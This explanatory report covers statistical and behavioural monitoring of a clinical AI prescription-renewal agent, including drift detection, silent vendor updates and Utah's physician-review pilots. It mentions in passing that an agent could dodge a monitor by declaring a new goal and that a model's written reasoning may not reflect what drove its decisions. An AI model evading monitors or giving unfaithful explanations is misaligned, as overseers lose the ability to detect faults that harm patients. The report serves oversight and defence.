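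A newer family of tests remains valid however often staff check the results. One simple version starts with the number 1 and multiplies it by 3 after each error and by about 0.98 after each correct decision. If the error rate is 1%, the expected value stays at 1, and the chance that the number ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, even if staff check it every minute.

But this version has no floor, so after a good year the number would be so small that it would take about 5,100 reviewed cases after a new fault began, or more than eight months, just to bring it back to 1. The clinics could instead start a fresh test each month. If 12 tests share the 5% chance of a false alarm, each needs a limit of 240 instead of 20, and the delay is about 21 days at best. In exchange, the chance of any false alarm in the year is at most 5%, compared with about 60% for the CUSUM chart with a threshold of 4.

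### Bristol and Shipman

Two British scandals have become the standard test cases for these methods in medicine. An unusually high number of babies died after heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary in the 1980s and 1990s. Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester, murdered patients, most of them elderly women, over more than two decades.

Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, applied the test to past death records to see when it could have raised an alarm. For Bristol, they used records of children under one who had heart surgery between 1984 and 1995, and the test could have raised an alarm after publication of the 1991 national register of heart operations. For Shipman, they used records of patients aged 65 and over between 1979 and 1997, and the alarm could have come in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the data source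 and the comparison group. Records from a team of heart surgeons in London showed no significant departure from expected results.

The 12-year gap for Shipman is the most useful result for anyone planning to monitor an agent, because the formula was the same in both cases and the gap came entirely from the choice of baseline and data. Setting a good threshold is also easier when the doctor is already under suspicion. A live system would have had to monitor thousands of family doctors, and the higher threshold needed to limit false alarms would probably have delayed Shipman's detection. Spiegelhalter and colleagues claim only that the test "might have been useful".

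Nobody has yet shown comparable results for clinical AI agents, but *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) proposes using both CUSUM and Wald's test to track how often clinicians disagree with an AI judge. An AI judge is a model that grades another system's output.

### Outcomes that arrive late

If the clinics rely on hospital admissions instead of clinician review, the evidence may arrive six weeks after the renewal. A patient who hasn't been admitted after one week can't yet be counted as a correct case. If staff count such cases as correct, they lower the score with decisions that may still turn out badly. Waiting the full six weeks for every patient avoids this, but the agent would make 168 extra wrong renewals in those 42 days alone.

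One remedy is a surrogate label, an earlier sign that stands in for the real outcome. The literature review *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a medical imaging system that uses a language model to extract diagnoses from radiologists' reports and compares them with the imaging model's predictions. When the two disagree, local staff can inspect the case. The review warns that the surrogate labels may also be wrong.

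A mediocre label can still be useful if it is fast and can be applied to every case. Suppose software reads the pharmacy's follow-up notes the same day, catches 80% of wrong renewals, and wrongly flags 1% of correct ones. A rise in the true error rate from 1% to 3% then raises the flag rate from 1.8% to 3.4%, which is harder to detect. If the clinics raise the threshold to keep 13 months between false alarms, an alarm takes about 1,000 cases. But the software can label all 200 requests a day, so the alarm comes after five days and 20 extra wrong renewals instead of 60.

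A change in the labelling software could be mistaken for a fault in the agent. If the software began to flag 3% of correct renewals, the share of renewals flagged would rise to 3.8%, which is more than the agent's own fault would produce. Staff would need to check a sample of labels by hand before blaming the agent. They can still use the late outcomes, weeks afterwards, to confirm that the early labels were measuring the right thing.

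### Outcomes known for only some patients

Some outcomes never arrive. A patient may move to another doctor or stop answering the phone. The chest X-ray software from the first section also causes missing outcomes, because no radiologist reads the scans it reports as normal, and those scans therefore have no radiologist's report to extract a label from.

If the clinics learn of errors only from patients who call, the number they find depends on who calls. A new phone line could raise the count and a long queue could lower it, even if the agent hasn't changed. A random sample avoids this because every request has a known chance of review. It also lets the clinics review some groups more than others, as long as they correct for the difference. Dolin and colleagues suggest actively choosing which cases to label, so that each label provides more information.

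The usual correction is inverse weighting, in which each reviewed case counts as one divided by its chance of review. Suppose clinicians review half of the complicated requests and 5% of the simple ones. An error in a complicated request then counts as two errors, and an error in a simple one counts as 20. The estimate is right on average but varies widely, so a few errors that happen to turn up in simple cases can set off an alarm. Feng and colleagues (2022) warn that very small chances of review can raise the false-alarm rate even when the weights are exact. When patients decide for themselves whether to return, nobody knows the right weights.

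### Outcomes changed by the agent's own action

Suppose the renewal agent predicts that a patient is likely to suffer kidney damage and refers her to a clinician, who changes the drug. If the change prevents the damage, the records look the same as they would if the prediction had been wrong.

In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) study this problem with a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Clinicians arrange early follow-up appointments for high-risk patients, which keeps some of them out of hospital. In simulations, a monitoring chart that did not account for this effect was the fastest method at detecting a rise in risk across all patients, but could be one of the slowest when the risk rose only for some.

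A simple remedy is to monitor only the patients who received no extra treatment, since nobody altered their outcomes. The 2022 paper shows that this works under either of two conditions, provided the monitor checks how often patients with a given predicted risk have the bad outcome rather than overall accuracy. Either treatment decisions must depend only on the prediction and other recorded facts, or, if clinicians also use unrecorded facts, the resulting bias must stay constant over time.

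The second condition could fail if clinicians begin to suspect the model and rely more on their own judgement just as its performance declines. When the researchers simulated these two changes together, the chance of detection fell by 30%, though they consider the coincidence unlikely. Too much trust in the model can also delay detection. When clinicians treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, and the true risk rose mainly among those patients, few of the affected patients remained in the monitored group and the alarm came much later.

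Another remedy is to choose some patients' treatment at random, which provides the missing comparison. However, *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* notes that ethical, regulatory or clinical constraints may rule out an untreated group. In the 2023 simulations, random assignment sped up detection when the change affected patients who got the follow-up appointment, but slowed it when the change affected those who didn't, because randomizing left fewer patients without one.

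The best-performing method in those simulations checked whether the model's predictions had become too confident for any group of patients. It needs neither random treatment nor inverse weights. However, its alarms are harder to interpret, since an alarm may come from a small group for whom the predictions were wrong from the start. Feng and colleagues judge it a reasonable choice for their example, though the hospital might first have to recalibrate the model.

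When an agent acts on its own, its decision follows from its inputs, so a complete record of those inputs removes the worry about unrecorded clinical judgement. But the agent renews every prescription below its risk limit and refers every patient above it, so weighting can't show what would have happened to the referred patients had it renewed their prescriptions. The clinics can still observe the results of wrong renewals, the more dangerous mistake, by following up the patients who received the drug. They can't learn from outcomes alone how many of the 56 daily referrals were unnecessary.

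### Faults in small groups

The average error rate can stay steady while the agent gets much worse for a few patients. Suppose one laboratory serves a tenth of the clinics' patients, who account for 20 requests and two reviews a day, and all the blank kidney results from the previous section come from that laboratory. The four extra wrong renewals a day would then raise these patients' error rate from 1% to 21%. A separate chart for them would need about 19 reviewed cases, or nine to ten days, to detect the increase, while the chart for all patients would take 15 days.

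A milder fault in the same group is far harder to detect. If the group's error rate rises from 1% to 3%, the rate for all patients rises only from 1% to 1.2%. The group's own chart needs 300 reviewed cases to detect the change, which takes 150 days at two reviews a day. In that time, the agent makes 60 extra wrong renewals, the same number as when the fault affected everyone, but all of them affect one-tenth of the patients. Reviewing all 20 of the group's daily requests would require 18 more reviews a day and would cut the delay to 15 days and the extra errors to six.

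Ten charts for ten separate groups don't produce more false alarms than one chart for everybody, because each chart receives only a tenth of the reviews. But if the clinics divided the same patients in several ways, with separate sets of charts for age, sex, language, clinic and drug, the charts would together give a false alarm about every 11 weeks instead of every 13 months.

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested subgroup monitoring on synthetic patients. They used a CUSUM chart to track the gap in error rates between patients with commercial insurance and those who were uninsured or on Medicaid, the US public programme for people with low incomes. In each of 48 runs, they made the model miss more high-risk patients in the second group. Raising the alarm threshold from the lowest of three settings to the highest lengthened the interval between false alarms from 10 batches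 to 52, with 1,200 patients in each batch. The average delay in detecting a fault rose from about 1,800 patients to 3,400, and the number of faults detected fell from 41 to 38. These averages exclude runs with no alarm, so they understate the delay.

The errors also clustered by simulated population. At the middle threshold, all 27 false alarms came from one of the three populations, and seven of the eight missed faults came from another. A threshold that works in one hospital may therefore fail in another, but three simulated populations are not enough to estimate how often this happens.

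A test that finds no problem can also be uninformative if the groups are small. In the same study, an 11-percentage-point gap in error rates between age groups was not statistically significant for any of the 16 diseases. The smallest age group had so few patients with the disease that the test could reliably detect only gaps of about 33 points. Roy and colleagues recommend reporting the smallest detectable gap beside each result, so that readers can tell a group without a problem from one with too few patients to reveal it.

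## Detecting changes in how the agent behaves

With 20 reviewed requests a day, the CUSUM chart takes about 15 days to detect that wrong renewals have tripled, mostly because wrong renewals are rare. But the renewal agent queries a database, asks questions, reads blood results and then renews or refers 200 times a day, and software can store every step as it happens. If those steps change, the clinics can find out within days or even hours, though they may not yet know whether the new behaviour is better or worse.

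### What can change when the hospital changes nothing

A hospital may be running a different agent from the one it tested, even if it hasn't changed any settings. One cause is a silent update. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) lists what a provider can change behind a fixed model name: the model itself, its numerical precision, the provider's hidden instructions, the safety filters, the amount of computation allowed for each answer, and the routing of requests. DeepSeek, for example, kept the name `deepseek-chat` for 19 months while moving it through ten documented releases. These changes weren't silent, because DeepSeek published them, but a clinic that didn't read the release notes would have seen the same name throughout.

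Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that sell access to their own models on how well they disclose changes to those models. All nine offered dated or versioned names, and five documented a way to request one fixed version. Only two published a list showing which version each general name currently points to. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request is the one described in the published safety tests. One person scored the companies using public documents and ordinary access, and a co-author then checked the evidence. The study measured only disclosure, so it can't show how often silent updates happen or how much they alter the answers.

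Requesting a fixed model version is a sensible precaution, but the provider can still change the filters and routing around it. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes three bugs that affected Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in August and early September 2025. Routing errors affected up to 16% of requests, and another bug inserted stray characters into the output, even though customers' software was calling the model exactly as before.

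The vendor's instructions to the model, called the prompt, can change too. A vendor might reword one sentence to settle a complaint and change how the agent handles unrelated cases. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), a proposal for banks, recommends storing a hash of each approved prompt. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it changes if even one character does. Every time the agent runs, the system compares the current prompt's hash with the stored one and suspends the agent if they differ. This check takes almost no computation and catches any edit to the prompt, but it can't detect changes on the provider's side.

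The agent relies on documents and tools for facts, so its decisions can change if someone replaces a dosing guideline or a search starts to return an old edition first. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) lists outdated evidence and wrongly retrieved memories among the reasons a fluent answer can be wrong. In an earlier example, a laboratory's change to its file format also altered the agent's decisions, although the model and the prompt stayed the same.

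Stored memory is the least obvious cause. Some agents keep notes about their users between sessions, and these notes can influence unrelated tasks. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, using 105 invented work tasks in seven fields, including healthcare. Each agent's memory held five or six notes about the user's private life, which were either neutral or described a trait, such as hating to wait or always buying the cheapest option. The researchers counted how many important settings in the agent's tool calls moved to a worse value, such as "quick" validation instead of "comprehensive". Across eight models, neutral notes shifted 5% to 12% of these settings, and notes about a trait shifted 38% to 83%.

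These are worst cases, because the team had a language model rewrite the scenarios repeatedly to make the effect as large as possible. Some of the effect came from words that the notes shared with the task. When the researchers swapped the notes between scenarios so that no words matched the task, the effect was 85% of its original size in one model and 41% in another. A renewal agent with a note that a patient dislikes long forms might therefore skip a safety question, and it might do so for more patients as its notes accumulate.

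### Running the same cases on each version

The most direct way to detect a change in an agent is to rerun cases it has already handled. The clinics could choose 200 past requests, have clinicians agree on the right decision for each, and run them in a copy of the system that can't send anything to a pharmacy. They would store the results for the accepted version and run the cases again whenever a new version appears. They would also need to run the cases on a schedule to catch silent updates.

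Each case needs several runs because language models choose their words partly at random. Suppose the agent renews a borderline request 80% of the time and refers it 20% of the time. Two single runs of the same version will then disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). If the clinics instead run the case five times and take the majority decision, two such sets disagree only 11% of the time. The measure of change is then

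> share changed = cases with a different majority decision ÷ all cases.

To see how much of the difference is due to chance, the clinics should first compare the accepted version with itself. Suppose two sets of runs on that version differ in three of the 200 cases, and the new version differs from the accepted one in 15. Twelve of those 15 cases moved from referral to renewal, and three moved the other way. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur 3.5% of the time, so the new version is probably less cautious. This calculation is McNemar's test, which leaves out the 185 cases that stayed the same.

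The overall referral rate would hide much of this. It falls only from 28% to 23.5%, and if the 15 changes had split eight to seven, it would hardly have moved. Similarly, Chishti and colleagues cite work showing that a new model can be better on average and still fail at tasks the old one got right.

If the clinics ran all the cases every night, they would usually detect a silent update within a day, provided it affected some of those cases. But running each of the 200 cases five times makes 1,000 runs, which is five times the agent's daily work. The clinics could instead run a few dozen cases every night, and the full set when a new version is announced or the small set shows a change. They should also check their contracts, because Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking, either by name or through broader terms about competing products. It would be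 better to get written permission, even though a hospital that tests its own agent is hardly a competitor.

### What comparisons between versions have found

In the best-known comparison, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same questions. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, the result Chishti and colleagues cite.

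The main objection is that the study showed changed behaviour, not lost ability. A program may fail to run only because the model has put formatting symbols around correct code. On a test where each question has two possible answers, a model that guesses can score much higher or lower just by switching its usual guess. The distinction between behaviour and ability matters a lot for judging whether a model has become less capable, but less for a hospital, whose software may stop working in either case.

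In *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules*, Effraimidis, Kasotas and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot 12 thyroid cases in April 2024 and repeated them 11 months later with the same prompt. ChatGPT changed its answer in four cases, Copilot in five and Gemini in seven. Gemini had publicly moved to a new version, but the paper's main text lists only one version each for ChatGPT and Copilot.

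Chance could explain much of this apparent evidence of silent updates. Each chatbot apparently answered each case once on each date. If an unchanged model gave its usual answer 80% of the time and the same alternative otherwise, about four of its 12 answers would differ between the two dates. Agreement with guidelines rose from eight cases to ten for both ChatGPT and Copilot, and from five to six for Gemini. But according to the paper, ChatGPT and Copilot each moved three answers towards the guidelines and two away. That would be a net gain of one, not two, so the paper's account of the direction of change is unreliable.

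In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) trained a very small language model (0.5 billion parameters) on wrong medical advice, then gave the original and retrained versions the same 93 prompts describing urgent symptoms. The share of answers that recommended urgent care fell from 29.0% (27 answers) to 10.8% (10 answers). A control version trained in the same way on correct advice showed no significant change, so the content of the training caused the drop.

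The experiment shows that fewer than 100 well-chosen cases can reveal a large change. It doesn't show how often ordinary updates cause one, because the researchers were trying to damage the model. The original model was also unfit for real patients, since it recommended urgent care in fewer than a third of the emergencies. The team judged the answers by searching for key phrases, which can miss advice in unusual wording.

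The same team looked for the cause of the change. In one example, examining only the new version suggested that it relied most on the word "headache". Comparing the two versions showed that "mild" had gained the most influence, which fits a model that has learned to play symptoms down. This method needs access to the model's internals, which clinics that rent a model don't have. They can still add or remove "mild" in a test case and see whether the decision changes. They should also keep the old version's answers, since they can't run that version after the provider withdraws it.

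### Setting limits for an update

A single pass mark can hide a serious failure in a small group of cases. Chishti and colleagues recommend that users of a model write down what it must do, group the test cases by the kind of harm a failure would cause, and set a pass mark for each group. A person reviews any update that misses a pass mark before anyone adopts it. For the renewal agent, the clinics might accept no wrong renewals in cases involving pregnancy but tolerate a few badly worded messages.

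In their small trial, they ran 25 programming prompts three to five times each on seven Claude models. Database and login functions stayed stable, while tasks that required a strict format varied more. A database function passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 on one day and failed one the next, which they take as a sign of a silent change. But identical prompts also passed in some runs and failed in others, so chance is at least as good an explanation. They set their limits by intuition and say that nobody yet has a principled way to choose them or to know whether a set of prompts covers enough.

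A clinic that holds an update back must also decide when to adopt it. Clinics that have requested a fixed version can test the next one before adopting it. If an update is silent, the agent is already using it when the clinic runs the test, so the test can only help someone notice the change sooner.

### Monitoring shared abilities instead of single tasks

A hospital may use one language model for a dozen purposes, and separate tests and charts for each would take a lot of work. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes organising monitoring around the abilities those uses share, such as summarising, extracting facts, classifying and translating.

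They argue that an older clinical model loses accuracy as patients change because it learned one task from one group of patients. A general language model wasn't trained on the hospital's patients to do that task, so nobody can assume it will decline for the same reason. Its failures are more likely to come from prompts, outdated knowledge or the way people use it. If several tasks depend on the same ability, a weakness in that ability should affect all of them.

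Kellogg and colleagues illustrate this with an invented hospital that uses a model to write discharge summaries, visit notes and instructions for patients. Each tool sometimes leaves out information, but too rarely to attract attention. When staff combine the reports, they see that the omissions occur when the input is very long. A single step that shortens the input fixes all three.

A combined chart can detect a shared fault much sooner than separate charts. Suppose clinicians review 20 outputs a day from each of three tools, and a shared fault raises every tool's error rate from 1% to 3%. By the calculation used for the renewal agent, detecting the change takes about 15 days on each separate chart, but a combined chart reaches the required 300 cases in five. If only one tool has the fault, the combined error rate rises to just 1.7%, and the combined chart takes about 20 days to detect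 the change, compared with about 15 for that tool's own chart.

That is a good reason to keep separate charts for dangerous tasks, and Kellogg and colleagues accept that very high-risk uses will probably still need their own monitoring. The proposal is untested, and nobody has settled which abilities belong on the list. It also suits an agent less well than a writing tool, because a renewal agent that stops asking about new medicines may still summarise and classify perfectly.

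### Monitoring the action record

Fixed tests run chosen cases on a copy of the system, so they can miss faults that depend on live databases, stored memories or unusual patients. To catch these faults, the clinics can compare the agent's recent action records with a baseline. Useful measures include how often the agent calls each tool, the order of its steps, the checks it skips and the share of requests it refers.

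Skipped checks are the easiest changes to detect. Suppose the agent must ask about new medicines before every renewal, but after an unannounced update it asks only two patients in three. Of its 144 renewals a day, 48 will lack the question, and the first omission will probably occur within a few renewals of the update. If the rule has no exceptions, one missing question is enough to trigger an alarm. The error chart might never reveal this fault, because most patients have no new medicine to mention. However, the record shows only that the agent asked, so an agent that asks and then ignores the answer would pass.

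The number and order of tool calls can reveal other faults. If the agent used to query the prescription database once per request and now queries it twice, the first query may be failing. If the agent starts sending the renewal before it reads the kidney result, it still makes the same calls, so each tool's share of calls doesn't change. To detect this, the monitor has to count how often each step follows another.

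The referral rate needs some statistics because it varies from day to day. The renewal agent normally refers 56 of 200 requests, or 28%. If it refers only 40 one day, or 20%, then

> z = (0.28 − 0.20) / √(0.28 × 0.72 / 200) = 2.5.

The fall is 2.5 standard deviations, which is too large to confidently attribute to chance. If the clinics set an alarm for days with 40 or fewer referrals, it would go off about once every five months with no change in the agent. If the true rate had fallen to 20%, the alarm would go off on about half of all days, so detecting the fall would take two days on average.

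The agent would then be renewing 16 prescriptions a day that it used to refer. If four of those were wrong, this would match the fault from the first section. The clinics would discover the fault after about eight extra wrong renewals, instead of 60 with the error chart.

Some harmful faults move the referral rate less than this. The blank kidney results lowered it by only four referrals a day, a one-day z-score of 0.6.

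### A planned change looks the same

Suppose instead that clinicians find the agent too cautious because it refers many patients who don't need a doctor. The vendor adjusts it, as Doctronic plans to do with its own system, and referrals fall from 28% to 20%. z is again 2.5, and the same alarm goes off. The agent again renews 16 more prescriptions a day, but this time all 16 are correct. A reviewer who sees only the referral rate can't tell this improvement from the fault.

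A dated list of planned changes helps staff interpret the alarm, but a silent update could arrive in the same week as a planned adjustment. The list is therefore more useful if the vendor states each change's expected effect in advance. If an adjustment is expected to reduce referrals to 20% and they fall to 12%, something else has probably changed too.

The surest way to tell the difference is to look at the patients affected. If the earlier version is still available, staff can run the day's 200 requests through it in the test copy and see which ones it would have referred. Clinicians then read those cases, about 16 in all. A random sample of 20 requests would include only one or two of them.

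### Comparing requests of the same kind

The referral rate can also fall because the mix of requests has changed. Suppose the 200 daily requests consist of 160 simple ones, of which the agent refers 20%, and 40 complicated ones, of which it refers 60%. That gives 32 + 24 = 56 referrals, or 28%. If the clinics then send the complicated requests to a doctor and 40 more simple ones take their place, the agent will refer 40 of 200, or 20%. The drop sets off the alarm, although the agent treats each kind of request as before.

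The remedy is to compare the agent's behaviour only within the same goal. Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025) call this goal-conditioned drift detection in *MI9*, a framework from the bank Barclays. For each goal, their monitor stores how often the agent uses each type of step and tool, along with features of the sequence. It then measures the distance between recent behaviour and the baseline for that goal. For quantities such as response time, it tests whether recent values tend to be higher or lower than earlier ones.

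In this design, the agent declares its own goal, so a faulty agent could avoid the comparison by declaring a new one. Wang and colleagues therefore accept a new baseline only if the declared change fits the observed behaviour and outside information. For the renewal agent, the clinics can use a simpler method and classify each request by drug and number of medicines before the agent receives it.

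Splitting the requests leaves fewer cases in each group. If the referral rate for the 40 complicated requests fell from 60% to 50%, one day's data would give an unremarkable z of 1.3, while a week's data would give 3.4. New goals have no baseline, so Wang and colleagues suggest using one from a similar goal or starting with cautious limits.

In a simulation of 1,033 invented scenarios, the whole framework detected 99.8% of violations, compared with 94.0% and 68.5% for two combinations of existing tools. Google's Gemini models wrote the scenarios and logs and judged the results. The paper gives no separate score for the drift monitor, so the 99.8% doesn't show how well that part works. The scenarios may also be tidier than a real clinic's records.

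### Two thresholds instead of one

If an alarm automatically suspended the agent, the clinics would have to choose between frequent needless stops and slow detection. Narayanan and Nagaraj suggest two thresholds. A distance above the lower one starts a review of recent cases while the agent keeps working. The agent stops if the distance exceeds 1.5 times the lower threshold, or if nobody resolves the first alarm within a set number of days.

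For referrals, a fall of 16, to 40 or fewer in a day, would start a review, and a fall of 24, to 32 or fewer, would stop the agent. If nothing has changed, chance alone would cause a needless review about every five months and stop the agent less than once in 25 years.

Narayanan and Nagaraj tested their rule on 17 simulated agents, using artificial vectors (lists of numbers) in place of real behaviour. The ten unchanged agents stayed at about 0.6 to 0.9 times the lower threshold, and the seven altered ones reached 3.3 to 8.3 times that threshold. The two groups were clearly separated, but the alterations were large. No agent landed between 1 and 1.5 times the lower threshold, where the two-stage rule differs from a single threshold, so the simulation didn't test the benefit of adding a second one.

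The threshold will be too strict if it is estimated from samples of the wrong size. The baseline for the most important agents contained 500 samples, and each later comparison used 100. Splitting the baseline into halves of 250 and measuring the distance between them underestimates the ordinary variation in these comparisons, because the variance of a difference between two averages grows with 1/m + 1/n, where m and n are the numbers of samples. That sum is 0.008 for the two halves and 0.012 for the real comparison. In the simulation, a threshold based on the halves flagged about 90% of unchanged agents in this group, instead of the intended 5%. Drawing random samples of 500 and 100 from the baseline solved the problem.

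### How quickly agents might drift

An agent might also change over a long session without an update, as its earlier steps accumulate and influence later ones. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, cite a simulation by Rath of 847 workflows in which task success fell by 42%. The median onset was 73 interactions, and the middle half fell between 52 and 114. They use these figures to argue that an agent without adaptive controls will cross a safety limit within hundreds of operations after the first sign of trouble.

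At 200 requests a day, the renewal agent would reach 73 requests in under nine hours. But if it starts each request with no memory of earlier ones, it has no long session in which to drift, and the figure has little bearing on it. For an agent that does keep its history, the clinics could compare how it handles early and late requests in the same session, and restart it more often if the handling differs.

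The workflows were simulated, so 73 is not an estimate for any real clinical agent. Marín and Chaudhary also cite a two-week laboratory exercise with live agents that produced 11 case studies of failure, but the participants were trying to make the agents fail. Marín and Chaudhary's own monitor, which tracks outcomes and tool calls, has no measured results yet.

### Why written reasoning is a weak signal

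Many language models write out steps of reasoning before they act, and a monitor can check that text as well. Narayanan and Nagaraj give the example of an agent that approves 73% of credit applications both before and after a change, but for different reasons. A monitor that only counted approvals would miss the difference. They propose converting each piece of reasoning into a vector that represents its meaning, averaging the vectors, and measuring the angle between the recent average and the baseline.

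An agent's explanation may not describe what produced its decision. Narayanan and Nagaraj cite research showing that features of the input can influence a model's answer without appearing in its explanation, and that the extent of this varies by model and task. So an agent's decisions could change while its explanations stay the same. A silent update might also shorten the explanations without changing any decisions. Narayanan and Nagaraj therefore treat a shift in the reasoning as grounds for review, not proof of a fault.

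Some systems don't expose the agent's reasoning at all. Wang and colleagues note that when software reaches a model through a simple connection to the provider, monitoring is mostly limited to the agent's actions.

The text, where available, is more useful when staff check it against the action record. If the renewal agent writes that it checked a patient's kidney function, but the record contains no request for the result, the clinics have found a fault in a single case without needing a baseline.

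## Clinician review after the agent has acted

A monitor can show that the renewal agent now refers fewer patients, but a clinician still has to judge whether it should have referred the patients it didn't. Utah is the clearest example of a regulator organising this review. The state lets several companies' software prescribe provided that physicians check the prescriptions, at first before each one goes out and later only afterwards.

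### Three stages in Utah

Doctronic's software renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. It may not start a drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. Legion Health runs a similar pilot whose software must hand over any patient with signs of mania or suicidal thoughts. Nolla Health's software diagnoses mild acne and prescribes new treatments, but only creams and gels. The stages below come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Doctronic, that office's answers to frequently asked questions, and the Utah Department of Commerce's summary of the Legion pilot.

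| Pilot | Before action | After action | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | A physician approves every renewal for the first 250 patients | Physicians review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |
| Legion Health | A physician approves the first 250 requests; agreement must exceed 98% | Intensive review of the next 1,000; agreement must exceed 99% | Random sample each month |
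| Nolla Health | Two physicians approve every prescription; agreement must reach 95%, with no missed hard stops | Weekly review | At least 10% each month |

(A hard stop is a rule that forces the software to hand the patient to a person, for example because she is pregnant.)

Accounts differ on how many cases are reviewed in Doctronic's second stage. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases in that stage. The signed agreement requires physicians to review every case in the second stage and reserves the 5–10% samples for the third. The state's list of later changes to the agreement doesn't mention the share of cases reviewed, so the agreement is the better guide. The 10% figure probably applies to the third stage.

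The change on that list that does matter is the new threshold for leaving the first stage. Doctronic could originally leave after 250 cases in total, but now each group of drugs must reach 250 filled prescriptions separately. Under the old rule, a drug that accounted for 1% of renewals would have contributed two or three of the 250 cases, so physicians would have learned almost nothing about it before they started reviewing its renewals after the fact.

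The pilots' status in December 2026 is unclear. Fierce Healthcare still placed Doctronic in the first stage seven months after its January launch, and that is its last confirmed stage. Its agreement ran only until October 2026 unless the state extended it. The state's undated published answers describe an extension as undecided and mention no move to the second stage. They also don't give Nolla's current stage, which remains unconfirmed.

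### Doctronic's first results

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review them agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of the recommended cases. The software referred the remaining 28% to a physician, who judged 69% of these referrals appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

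For every 100 requests, the software recommended 72 renewals. The first physician accepted about 66, the second accepted another four, and neither accepted the remaining two. At the same rate, an agent handling 200 requests a day would issue about four renewals daily that neither physician would accept. Not all of them would be wrong, since a physician who wants a blood result before renewing may find that it is normal.

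The 97% is generous because the second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned. A second reading of the 66 accepted cases would surely have raised some new questions. If the two physicians are equally strict, it should have raised about four, the same number that the second physician settled. Both physicians would then have accepted about 62 of the 72 renewals, or 86%. This estimate is rough, partly because the second physician may have known what the first had asked for, but it shows how much the result depends on whether one physician's acceptance is enough or both must accept.

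According to slides from the State of Utah, physicians agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the software or the physicians were right. The sample was also small, and all the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) criticised the pilot in March for having no plans for an independent evaluation. The state has since started one.

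A deeper problem with using agreement as a measure is that a physician and an agent can agree and both be wrong if they lack the same information. The reviewers judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered, so they may not have known about anything important it missed. In a memo of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) says the prescription database may lack recent kidney and liver results, blood pressure, a record of a new pregnancy, and a hospital's note that it had stopped the drug.

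The memo argues that other prescribers often work with just as little information. Utah pharmacists may give an emergency refill without asking the prescriber, and busy clinics approve many renewals without looking closely at recent results. But the memo concedes that pharmacists talk to their patients and may remember them, and that a full record matters most in long-term treatment. It recommends that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video visit, without requiring either.

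The memo also argues that the list of permitted drugs already excludes those that need routine laboratory monitoring. This is doubtful, because the list includes levothyroxine, whose dose doctors normally adjust using blood tests. It also includes chlorthalidone, and the memo itself calls for patients taking that drug to have a blood test on file.

### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in a letter on 20 April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter. According to TechTarget, the signatories argued that a renewal requires a fresh assessment of the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. The American College of Physicians similarly objected to any renewal without a physician's review at the time.

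The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), two directors replied that a physician was reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They pointed to Doctronic's monthly reports and the state's power to cancel the pilot. They invited the board to help review the data but reminded it that its role was advisory. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the programme was a doctor, though the state has since formed a working group with the board.

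The state's answer is reasonable for the first stage, provided the physicians catch the errors. But the board's objection is strongest for the later stages, when prescriptions go out before anyone has read them. The state's case for those stages rests on evidence from the first, so it depends on how much 250 cases can show.

### What 250 clean cases can show

If serious errors occur at a rate p, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record is

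> p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 / n.

With 250 clean cases, this limit is 1.2%, and with 100 it is 3%. At 1.2%, nearly two of the renewal agent's 144 daily renewals would contain a serious error. Another 1,000 clean cases would lower the limit to 0.24%, or about one serious error every three days. The true rate may well be far lower, but these clean cases are too few to show that.

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a web page that describes the pilot about three months after launch, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. The company's analyses rated the risk in cases of disagreement from none to "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who attacked the system found possible weaknesses. Because physicians were approving every renewal, the lack of reported incidents reflects their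 work as well as the software's. The software's own performance has to be judged from the recommendations they rejected.

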